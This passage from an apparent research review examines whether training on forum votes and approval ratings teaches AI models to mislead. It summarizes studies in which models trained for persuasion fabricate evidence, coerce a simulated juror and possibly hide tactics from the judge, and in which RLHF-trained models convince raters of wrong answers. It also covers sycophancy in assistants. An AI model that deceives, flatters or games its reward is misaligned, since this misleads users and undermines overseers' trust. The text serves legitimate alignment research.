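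GPT-4o's judgments seem fairly reliable, since human checkers agreed with 88 of the 100 they reviewed. But "disinformation" covers very different kinds of errors. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80, which is false but looks more like a careless error than an attempt to attract an audience. In another, a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product listing never mentioned the material. That invented detail is closer to what critics of vote training fear.

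### How far a simulated audience can stand in for a real one

El and Zou also tested some of the messages on people. Participants compared Llama's product descriptions from before and after training with text feedback, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The audience simulated by GPT-4o mini had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted human taste well in this case.

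The human test covered only the sales task, so it doesn't show whether real readers would have preferred Qwen's less accurate social media posts. El and Zou point out that people can use outside knowledge to punish fabrications, which might reduce the problem. On a forum they can also downvote an answer or correct it in a reply. The simulated characters could only choose between two messages, and because one model played all 20, they probably shared many blind spots.

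The side effects also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the trained models won at least as convincingly on average. Populist language still rose by 19% on average and misrepresentation by 18%, but disinformation in the election task didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell by 6%. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 77% with text feedback and fell by 12% with rejection fine-tuning.

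Some of this is probably chance. If the rest is real, it suggests that the choice of forum matters, because the same training produced different habits with different audiences.

### Persuading a simulated juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, applied much stronger pressure. They turned 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey court into a game. A Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. It had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant was guilty. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was:

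reward = juror's final belief − juror's initial belief

A juror's belief in guilt is scored from 0 to 1. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. Before training, the 4B prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 and the 8B prosecutor raised it by 0.37. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, each raised it by 0.86, which left the juror almost certain of guilt.

The number of fabricated claims per game rose from about one to more than six. An AI judge looked for 42 persuasion tactics, 11 of which the researchers classed as misaligned. Of these, the three whose use increased most were false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, and "belief coercion," in which the prosecutor presses the juror directly, for example with "I urge you to update your belief." The 4B model gave false information in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror and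 in nearly all of them after training against the stubborn one. The trained models also fabricated more in two tasks they hadn't trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

Across 8,800 games, logical appeals were associated with larger changes in belief, as were misrepresentation and false information. The prosecutor could earn the reward without lying, but had no incentive to prefer honest tactics. Some of the fabrication may have been unintentional, because the models got worse during training at recognizing their own false claims.

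Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies. Listing the permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt and fine-tuning on honest examples each reduced misaligned tactics at first, but much of the benefit disappeared as training continued. In some cases the model used a tactic that its reasoning had identified as forbidden. Models trained to detect fabrications did so with near-perfect accuracy, but their behavior barely changed.

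Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned tactic the judge found. The table shows the changes over 200 steps of training with the list of tactics in the prompt.

| Training | Misaligned tactics per game (4B / 8B) | Change in juror's belief (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −56.7% / −55.3% | +27.3% / +26.0% |
| Penalty, after fine-tuning on honest examples from GPT-5.4 mini | −72.1% / −60.5% | +31.0% / +48.5% |

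The best combination made the models both more honest and more persuasive than they were at the start, but less persuasive than unrestricted training did. Unrestricted training increased the change in belief by about 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model. None of the tested rewards removed the misaligned tactics without losing some of that gain.

A fabrication that raises the juror's belief by 0.4 still earns 0.1 after the penalty. The formula also counts each tactic only once per game, so false claims after the first add no penalty. This may partly explain why deception fell less than coercion. The same Qwen model played the juror and judged the tactics, so the prosecutors could have learned to hide some tactics from it instead of giving them up.

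A reward based only on votes has the same gap as the outcome-only reward in this experiment, even though forum voters, unlike jurors, aren't facing someone paid to win. Both rewards record whether people were persuaded but not how. The penalty shows that developers can partly fill this gap if they can specify and detect the methods they object to.

### Convincing raters of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported an earlier and more alarming result in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes for each program.

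One reward model for the question-answering task learned from the choices of Chatbot Arena users, and another learned from people's judgments of similar answers. The programming model received its reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly run a few simple tests.

| Reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved |
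|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two simplest programming tests | +14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Wen and colleagues presented this as a possible unintended effect of ordinary RLHF.

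ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 re-examination, casts doubt on the earlier paper's evidence. It reports that the original code cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. In about 87% of cases the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question, so the model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was right. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

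The reviewers then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, no better than guessing, to 72%. Training made the model more truthful when a correct answer was possible and the reward model could recognize it.

The reviewers also tested the shortened passages with their other changes in place. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell disappeared. This shows that the missing text prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. It also undercuts the reviewers' statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern, since the text was still missing in this test. The newer model or the added reasoning must have played a part.

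The re-examination covers only one of the three experiments, and the reviewers didn't repeat the human tests. They found a milder version of the same problem in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions. That result is therefore weaker than it first appeared, but nobody has overturned it. The reviewers agree that optimizing for human feedback can give a model a reason to mislead people, but they dispute that this study shows how often it happens in normal training.

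Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that they limited the information to reflect real raters, who don't have time to check a long source. Forum voters have the same problem, as when they upvoted insecure Java code on Stack Overflow.

The original experiment is still a poor match for that situation, because it kept the facts from the answering model too, and a modern assistant often knows the correct answer. For forum votes, the most informative test would give the full passage to the answering model but not to the reward model. Neither team ran this test, which would show whether a model that could answer correctly learns to be merely convincing when nobody can check. With the reviewers' code, it might take only a few more training runs of about three days each.

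### What a direct test would need

The Hacker News titles are the only clear case here of a model learning engagement bait from forum votes. Wen and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues' Stack Exchange assistant as another failure, saying its answers were longer and worse. But AI judges mostly preferred that assistant in the comparison run by Singhal and colleagues, who didn't measure engagement bait. An assistant trained on votes could plausibly learn to write sensational or misleading answers, and the results with simulated audiences make this more plausible, but no one has shown that it happens.

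A direct test would start with a reward model trained only on forum votes. Researchers would use it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, saving copies of the assistant throughout training because a trick can appear as suddenly as the Google headline did. To isolate the effect of the votes, they would train a second assistant on the same threads with a reward that ignores votes.

The test questions should include some that ordinary voters can check and some that they can't. If training on votes makes an assistant mislead, false claims should increase mainly on the questions voters can't check. People with sources and enough time to use them would count false claims, exaggerated openings and missing warnings. Members of the forum would also choose between the two assistants' answers without knowing which was which. If they didn't prefer the vote-trained assistant's answers, it would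 have learned to exploit the reward model instead of what voters like.

Better simulations could reduce the cost. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated audience built from the behavior of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. Given a user's history and a new item, the model predicts whether that user will like, share, save or dislike it, and what they might comment. This audience is closer to a real readership than 20 invented biographies are. But a simulator trained on real posts can still misjudge text unlike anything its users have seen, which is how Corbitt's reward model went wrong.

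The test would also have to be large, because serious falsehoods may be rare both before and after training, as they were in El and Zou's sales task. Researchers would need more than 10,000 answers from each assistant, along with several training runs, to reliably detect a rise from 0.9% to 1.3%.

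## How pleasing a crowd differs from flattering a user

Forum votes and thumbs-up ratings both record human approval, but they train an assistant to please different people. Thumbs-up ratings teach it to please the person it is answering, which can produce sycophancy, in which an assistant tells the person asking what that person wants to hear. Forum votes come mostly from people outside the conversation and mainly reward conformity to the community's majority, which may think the asker is wrong.

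### One post, two signals

In an invented example, a man agrees to host his sister for a week. After she buys a nonrefundable flight, he cancels because he wants a quiet holiday. He posts the story on a forum and asks whether he was wrong. One commenter says it's his home and he owes nobody an apology. Another says he canceled too late and should pay for the flight.

| What most readers think | Reply that votes reward | Reply that his thumbs-up probably rewards |
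|---|---|---|
| He did nothing wrong | "You owe nobody an apology" | "You owe nobody an apology" |
| He was in the wrong | "You should pay for the flight" | "You owe nobody an apology" |

Community votes and the user's own thumbs-up favor the same reply when readers side with him. They conflict if readers blame him, unless he already feels guilty and wants a frank answer.

Now suppose his sister tells the story and asks whether she was wrong to get angry. If readers blame her brother, they will upvote the reply that takes her side. An assistant trained on their votes would tell him he was wrong and tell her she was right. An assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings would probably tell both they were right.

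The vote-trained assistant is more consistent, but not necessarily fairer. The readers whose votes trained it may have unusual ideas about what relatives owe each other, and the assistant would apply those ideas to everyone who asks. It could also be too harsh if those readers enjoy condemning people.

### A sycophantic model with votes in its training

Some evidence seems to link forum votes to sycophancy. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues asked models questions after a user had stated an opinion. In one example, a researcher named Alice says that recent progress in her field is remarkable, then asks whether most research in the field is on the wrong track. According to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer.

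Forum votes probably played a part in training these models, because Perez and colleagues followed the method of Bai and colleagues, who trained reward models on forum votes and then on crowdworkers' judgments. However, the models were about as sycophantic before reinforcement learning as after it. A reward model can't affect an assistant until that stage begins, so the votes can't have caused the original tendency, and at most the reward failed to remove it.

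Perez and colleagues suggested another way that forums could lead a model to flatter users. Pretraining text includes discussions between people with similar views, such as those on Reddit. A model that learns to continue those discussions may learn that the next speaker will probably agree. If this explanation is right, a developer who stopped using votes would still have the problem, because it comes from what people write, not what they upvote.

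Other base models (models with no fine-tuning) don't show the same tendency. The blog post *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* describes running one of Anthropic's tests on OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no tendency either way. A commenter reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic, while the earlier text-davinci-001 was much less so.

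The post's results cover questions about language research, not the political questions in the paper's best-known graph, although the paper found similar trends for both. Perez denied some readers' suspicion that Anthropic's starting models had already been partly trained to act as polite assistants, so the two companies' base models may differ because of the text they learned from. Neither set of results shows that rewarding upvoted answers makes a model sycophantic.

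### Raters who wrote the question

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the preferences themselves. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then predicted which response people had preferred:

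P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α measures how much that feature matters. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but reinforcement learning can amplify a preference of that size.

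Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers chose between replies to their own messages rather than judging as onlookers. Their choices therefore resemble a user's thumbs-up, although a paid worker may care less about the answer than someone with a real problem. The data contains no forum votes, so Sharma and colleagues' finding is evidence about feedback from the people who asked.

The researchers also tested the effect of optimizing for such preferences. They used the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant released in 2023. This reward model had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy: giving wrong answers to match the user's beliefs and repeating the user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the assistant became more likely to repeat mistakes and to praise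 work the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. Even a reward based partly on askers' choices therefore doesn't always make an assistant more sycophantic.

One of their experiments did use onlookers. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers, who had not stated the misconception themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and a reply that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

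People can therefore reward sycophancy without being flattered, if the agreeable reply convinces them. Forum voters who can't check an answer are in a similar position. But the test was demanding, because each agreeable reply was the one a reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Few forum threads contain replies selected so carefully to persuade.

### Assistants compared with a forum's verdicts

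The best evidence against a simple link between pleasing a crowd and flattering a user comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 assistants 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). On average, the assistants cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The top comment counted as the forum's verdict, and the assistants had to give a verdict with no explanation (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

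The researchers found a similar difference on 3,027 general requests for advice. The human answers came from top-voted Reddit comments or professional advice columnists. Of the human answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the asker had done, 39% approved. The assistants' approval rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. According to The Decoder, the lowest rate for any assistant was still 38 points above the human rate.

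If upvoted answers are much blunter than assistants' answers, training on votes might make assistants less sycophantic. But the 51% figure doesn't measure how indulgent the assistants are, because the forum had blamed every poster in the set, and an assistant that picked verdicts at random would have cleared about half of them.

An earlier study, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by testing eight assistants on 2,000 posters the forum had blamed and 2,000 it had cleared. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

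| Assistant | Blamed posters whom it cleared | Cleared posters whom it blamed | Share of all posters whom it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 44% | 25% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% | 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% | 36% |

The forum had cleared 50% of these posters, so the assistants were too lenient on average, but only by about 10 percentage points, and Gemini was too harsh. The researchers also tried asking for direct advice "even if critical," which improved six assistants' results on their main measure. With that request added for those six, the eight assistants cleared an average of 27% of the posters the forum had blamed, down from 44%. However, they also blamed 42% of the posters the forum had cleared, up from 25%, an increase that a test counting only lenient mistakes would not have shown.

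These tests also treat the forum's verdict as correct, so an assistant that copied the forum perfectly would be scored as making no mistakes, even if the verdicts were unfair. Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the forum may reflect the norms of a particular population, though their results held up when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead. The method is reasonable for ordinary assistants, but it would reward a vote-trained assistant for agreeing with the forum.

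The comparisons also do not show directly what a reward model would learn from votes. The researchers compared assistants' answers with top-voted human answers, while a reward model would learn from comparisons between answers with more votes and answers with fewer. People giving general advice on Reddit may be blunt whether or not anyone upvotes them. Votes on r/AmITheAsshole are more informative because they decide the verdict, so if a poster was blamed, any comment that cleared them must have received fewer votes.

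### Hearing both sides

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for flattery without assuming that the forum was right. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view, and asked 11 assistants to judge both versions. Even an assistant with unusual moral standards should side with only one of the two people. In 48% of pairs, the assistants told both narrators they had done nothing wrong.

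Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student audit of the test, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did this less often. The 48% figure may therefore not apply to assistants that reason before answering.

Cheng and colleagues assume that people would take the same side whoever was telling the story. Forum readers may not, because they usually hear only one version, and a sympathetic account from the other party might win them over too. In that case, training on their votes could also teach an assistant to side with the narrator.

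Other measures of sycophancy can count good manners as flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reworded people's comments to sound more receptive while keeping their conclusions, and the comments' sycophancy scores rose. The affected measures are based on features such as emotional validation and indirect wording, so an assistant could score as more sycophantic for kindly telling the man that he should pay for his sister's flight. Comparing verdicts mostly avoids this problem.

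### The same disputes judged by readers and participants

Cheng, Lee and colleagues also ran experiments that come close to comparing the two signals directly. They chose four disputes in which the forum had blamed the poster. About 1,600 participants imagined being that poster and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticized them.

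Participants rated the supportive replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. These replies also made them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. So on the four disputes from the forum, people in the poster's position preferred the opposite verdict to the one readers had upvoted, as in the second row of the invented example.

The comparison isn't exact, because forum users voted on comments by people, while the participants read replies by an AI model. In the conversations about real conflicts, the critical chatbot also had instructions to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Participants may have disliked its severity as much as its disagreement, and they might have responded better to a more tactful critic.

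The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how feedback from the person receiving an answer can affect a widely used assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes may have contributed, including a new reward based on users' ratings, and that the assistant's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. Unlike the users in the trial, some expert testers felt that the new version's behavior was slightly off. These testers were closer to onlookers than to ordinary users.

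### How votes could still teach flattery

Votes could make an assistant sycophantic even if askers never voted, because people often post where others agree with them. Suppose a developer combines equal numbers of threads from two forums, one where the majority holds view A and one where the majority holds view B. In each forum, 80% of askers share the majority's view and say so in their question, and the answer that supports the majority wins 98% of the time.

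Neither view wins more often overall. But if the reward model doesn't know which forum a thread came from, the asker's opinion is a useful clue. When an asker supports A, there is an 80% chance that the thread came from the forum that favors A. The chance that the answer supporting A won is therefore:

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.79

The loss is lowest when the reward model scores the answer that agrees with the asker about 1.3 higher than the other answer. The reward model has learned to favor agreement with whoever is asking, even though the voters in each forum were conforming to their own majority. Policy training would then teach the assistant to agree with its users.

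Naming the forum in the prompt, as Kumar and colleagues did, would remove this incentive in the example. The reward model would learn that A wins in one forum and B wins in the other, whatever the asker thinks. That would replace sycophancy with conformity, at least where the prompt names a forum.

A forum's general leniency could have a similar effect. Cheng, Yu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that readers of r/AmITheAsshole clear posters more often than they blame them. If they cleared 70%, a reward model that couldn't judge the details of a dispute would do best by scoring "you did nothing wrong" about 0.85 higher than "you were wrong." Until the model learned to recognize the cases in which readers blame the poster, it would favor clearing posters in general, including many whom readers would have blamed.

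Sycophancy and conformity therefore lead to the same answer when the asker shares the majority's mistaken belief or when a one-sided story misleads the readers. When the asker disagrees with the majority, they lead to different answers, and an assistant trained on votes might firmly contradict the asker. This would look like independent judgment but could be conformity.

### A test that would tell them apart

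A direct test would train two assistants from the same base model on the same posts and replies. One would learn from readers' votes on which reply was better, and the other from the judgment of the person who wrote the post. Any consistent difference between them would then come from who judged the replies. A third assistant, trained with labels unrelated to anyone's approval, would again serve as a control.

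The researchers would then change one thing at a time.

| Change | Sign of sycophancy | Sign of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| The other party to the dispute tells the story | The assistant clears both narrators | The assistant sides with the person the forum favors both times |
| The user states the opposite opinion | The answer changes to match | The answer stays with the majority |
| The training votes come from a forum with the opposite majority | The answer still matches the user's opinion | The answer changes with the forum |

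An assistant that answers consistently may be right rather than conforming, so the test should include factual questions on which the forum's majority is known to be wrong. For personal disputes, judges from outside the forum could hear both parties before deciding. The people involved should write their own accounts, since a model's retelling may leave out what made the original persuasive.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses suitable scores for the disputes, counting how often a model clears someone the forum blamed, blames someone the forum cleared, and clears both narrators. Reporting all three would keep an assistant from appearing honest just because it criticizes everyone. Using the outside judges' verdicts instead of the forum's would also keep an assistant from scoring well by copying the forum.

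A cheaper version of this experiment could use existing Stack Exchange data. Developers could take threads in which the asker accepted an answer, then train one reward model to prefer accepted answers and another to prefer answers with more votes. Both models would train on the same text, and their labels would differ only where the asker and the voters disagreed. Developers could then check which model gives higher scores to replies that repeat a user's mistake.

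This version would probably underestimate the difference between askers and onlookers, because voters tend to follow the asker's acceptance mark. Most Stack Exchange questions also give people little reason to flatter the asker. Praising the code won't help someone whose program keeps crashing. Finding no difference on Stack Exchange would therefore be weak evidence about questions like the brother's, where the asker may want to be told "you did nothing wrong."

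## Does curated fine-tuning remove what the votes taught?

Developers usually follow a vote stage with curated fine-tuning, so a defender of votes can argue that the later stage removes the bad habits votes teach. This defense works only if fine-tuning removes the harmful habits and keeps the useful ones, because developers include a vote stage expecting some of what it teaches to last.

Nobody seems to have tracked whether a harmful habit learned from forum votes survives curated fine-tuning. The available evidence is about useful skills, artificial rankings and habits learned at other stages of training. It suggests that whether fine-tuning removes a habit depends on the habit.

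### Two ways a habit could survive

A habit learned from votes could survive in the reward model's weights, because curated fine-tuning starts from the weights that the vote stage produced and changes them only to fit the curated pairs. A habit could also fade and then return if the people or AI models who labeled the curated data rewarded it too.

A simple model shows how the two differ. Suppose the reward model adds a fixed bonus w to any answer that has some trait, such as a joke. If both answers in a curated pair have the trait, or neither does, the bonus makes no difference to the gap between their scores and training leaves it alone. If raters don't care about the trait, a small bonus shrinks roughly like this:

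w after N pairs = w₀ × exp(−k × f × N)

Here w₀ is the bonus after the vote stage, f is the share of curated pairs in which only one answer has the trait, and k depends on the learning rate. If 1,000 pairs halve the bonus for a trait that differs in half of all pairs, halving it for a trait that differs in one pair in 200 would take 100,000 pairs. Rare habits can therefore survive training on a large curated dataset even when every rater would object to them.

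If raters like the trait, fine-tuning moves the bonus w toward a value that matches their preference instead of toward zero. When they choose the answer with the trait 60% of the time, w ends up near 0.4 regardless of where it started. The votes then have no lasting effect on w, but the finished reward model still rewards the trait.

In a real network, traits share weights, so learning something else can also weaken or strengthen a rare habit. How often this happens has to be measured.

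### Rankings that a reward model has to unlearn

Askell and colleagues encountered this problem in 2021, when they found that a reward model adapted better to later tasks if it had not learned the forum's rankings directly. The result surprised some of them.

Suppose voters preferred answer A to answer B. Ordinary training would teach the model to score A above B. The researchers replaced this pair with two others. In one, answer A had to score higher with the label "GOOD" than with the label "BAD". In the other, answer B had to score higher with "BAD" than with "GOOD". The model only had to learn whether an answer deserved its label, and never compared A with B.

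The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on tasks such as choosing the better summary, picking a plausible ending for a passage and judging ethical questions. With 500 curated pairs, the models that had trained on good-or-bad labels were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points. Results varied considerably between tasks.

Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings has already placed answers on a scale, and a new task may need a very different order, so fine-tuning first has to undo the old one. To test this, they made up 676 symbols, one for each ordered pair of capital letters, and ranked them arbitrarily. They pretrained models on copies of the ranking scrambled with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then fine-tuned each model on the original ranking.

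The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more examples a model needed to learn the correct one. When the scrambling was severe enough, a pretrained model learned more slowly than one with no pretraining. A model that had first learned only which symbols belonged in the top half did about as well as one that had first learned a moderately scrambled ranking.

This shows that a reward model doesn't simply drop an old ranking when it gets a new one. But the advantage shrank from 5 points to 2, which suggests that a few thousand curated pairs undid much of the difference between the two methods. Because both methods used the same votes, the comparison can't show how much either model kept from them.

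Another of their results points to a more lasting effect. Without the added text-prediction loss, their vote-trained models eventually did worse than models with no vote stage, so fine-tuning had not removed whatever made them worse.

The choice of forum, by contrast, may have had little lasting effect. When the researchers combined two models for judging summaries, one pretrained on Reddit and the other on Stack Exchange, accuracy rose by only about 0.5%. Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes, so these two had probably become quite similar. This is weak evidence because it covers only one task and only overall accuracy.

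### How long the benefits of votes last

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models with and without a vote stage on three curated collections: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and a collection from the RLHFlow project (800,000). The change in the vote stage's advantage is a rough measure of how long its effects last.

The table shows accuracy on OffsetBias, one of their tests with polished but faulty answers, after the researchers corrected for length and formatting.

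| Reward model | 7,000 curated pairs | 100,000 | 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72B, no vote stage | 83.1 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| 72B, vote stage | 89.8 | 88.1 | 87.5 |
| 7B, no vote stage | 78.9 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| 7B, vote stage | 86.6 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

The vote stage raised the 72B model's score by 6.6 points, or 8%, when followed by fine-tuning on 7,000 curated pairs, but made no difference when followed by 800,000. The vote-trained model had scored about 90% before any fine-tuning, so the larger collections seem to have removed some of its skill. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts simple features, and that the model ends up close to what the curated data alone would produce. The 7B model kept an advantage of 2.3 points.

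The same pattern appears more broadly. The next table shows the 72B model's average gain from the vote stage, in percentage points, for each type of test.

| Type of test | 7,000 curated pairs | 100,000 | 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8 tests) | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial (3 tests) | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective (3 tests) | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety (4 tests) | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

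Most of the benefit had disappeared by 800,000 pairs, but not on every test. On one set of mathematics problems the gain fell only from 7.2 points to 3.7, and on a helpfulness test labeled mainly by GPT-4 it rose from 0.8 to 1.6.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that the three collections differ in their prompts and judges as well as their size. The quality of the largest collection might therefore explain the fading just as well as its size does.

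The 7B models also provide the closest thing to evidence about a habit of style. In one test, the worse answer contains planted factual errors. After 800,000 curated pairs, the model with a vote stage was right 66.7% of the time, and the one without, 57.0%. Once the researchers corrected for length and formatting, both scored about 82%. Most of the gap came from how the two models responded to style, and the vote-trained model's scores needed less correction.

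The habit learned from votes was a good one here, and the 72B models showed no such difference. But the result suggests that a small reward model can keep some of the response to style it learned from votes, even after fine-tuning on 800,000 curated pairs.

### Why a fading skill proves little about a bad habit

The vote stage's advantage may disappear because the model without that stage improves, even if the model with it retains what it learned from votes. Curated data also teaches a reward model to spot errors, so two models trained on different data can reach the same accuracy and still score jokes or arguments about rent control differently.

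Curated fine-tuning removes a bad habit learned from votes only if the curated pairs contradict it often enough. A general collection may contain thousands of pairs in which one answer has a factual error but very few that compare a flippant answer with a useful one on the same everyday question.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of what remains, because it ignores how far apart two scores are. Suppose training on votes made the reward model score a slanted answer 1.3 higher than a balanced one, and fine-tuning removed 95% of that gap. The remaining 0.065 would change few results on a benchmark, but with a drift penalty of β = 0.05, that gap would still multiply the odds of the slanted answer by 3.7.

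### When curated data rewards the same habit

Fine-tuning on curated data sometimes counteracts what a model learned from votes. For instance, fine-tuning on either of the datasets whose annotators disliked jokes should weaken any preference for jokes that a model learned from Reddit. Movva and colleagues also found that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tend to vote against refusals. Training on those users' votes could offset the growing caution that Wang and colleagues saw in the models they trained on votes, but it could also make a model more likely to answer requests it should refuse.

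In other cases, both stages teach the same preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a curated collection used to train many leading reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on such data would strengthen any bias toward lists that a reward model had learned from a forum, or create one if it had none.

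AI judges can introduce biases that people don't share. The same researchers wrote opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and had GPT-4o write more and less flattering versions of an answer. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, while three commercial models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced forum votes with labels from judges like these might make an assistant conform less to the crowd but flatter users more.

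### Values left over from language pretraining

The most detailed evidence that preference training doesn't always remove what a model learned earlier comes from research on language pretraining, which happens before any training on votes. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models.

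They scored every token in a model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had found that a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

Christian and colleagues extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for individual achievement, which psychologists call agency, higher than Gemma-based models did. Gemma-based models ranked words for relationships, or communion, higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

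The difference was already present in the language models. The formula for the ideal policy, run backward, gives the reward that would turn an old policy p₀ into a new policy p₁:

r(y) = β × log(p₁(y) / p₀(y)) + a constant

The researchers treated Gemma as the old policy and Llama as the new one, and calculated which one-word answers such a reward would favor. Very rare words can produce huge probability ratios, so they multiplied the logarithm of each ratio by the word's average probability in the two models. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the difference tended to grow with model size.

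They then trained their own reward models, using the same preference data and settings for a 3B Llama model and a 2B Gemma model. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models' values narrowed for about the first third of training, then leveled off and never closed.

In another dataset, increasing the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000 reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. The source of the data made little difference.

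A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favored communion more strongly than the Gemma model did, and its gap from the other two remained even after training on about 100,000 pairs. The gap seemed to widen during training on the Skywork data. The researchers also examined Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and still found a striking gap. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the base model's values too.

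The inherited values came from ordinary text, not forum votes. Pretraining typically uses trillions of tokens, compared with about 30 billion in the Qwen team's vote stage, so habits from votes may be shallower and easier to remove. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, which probably preserves more of the original model than full fine-tuning would. Still, the result fits the idea that rarely contested preferences last longest, since few curated pairs are likely to involve a choice between love and freedom.

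### Learning a habit and then unlearning it

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) tested whether preventing unwanted behavior works better than removing it later. Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small language models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, aiming to discourage offensive text, personal information and badly formatted Python code.

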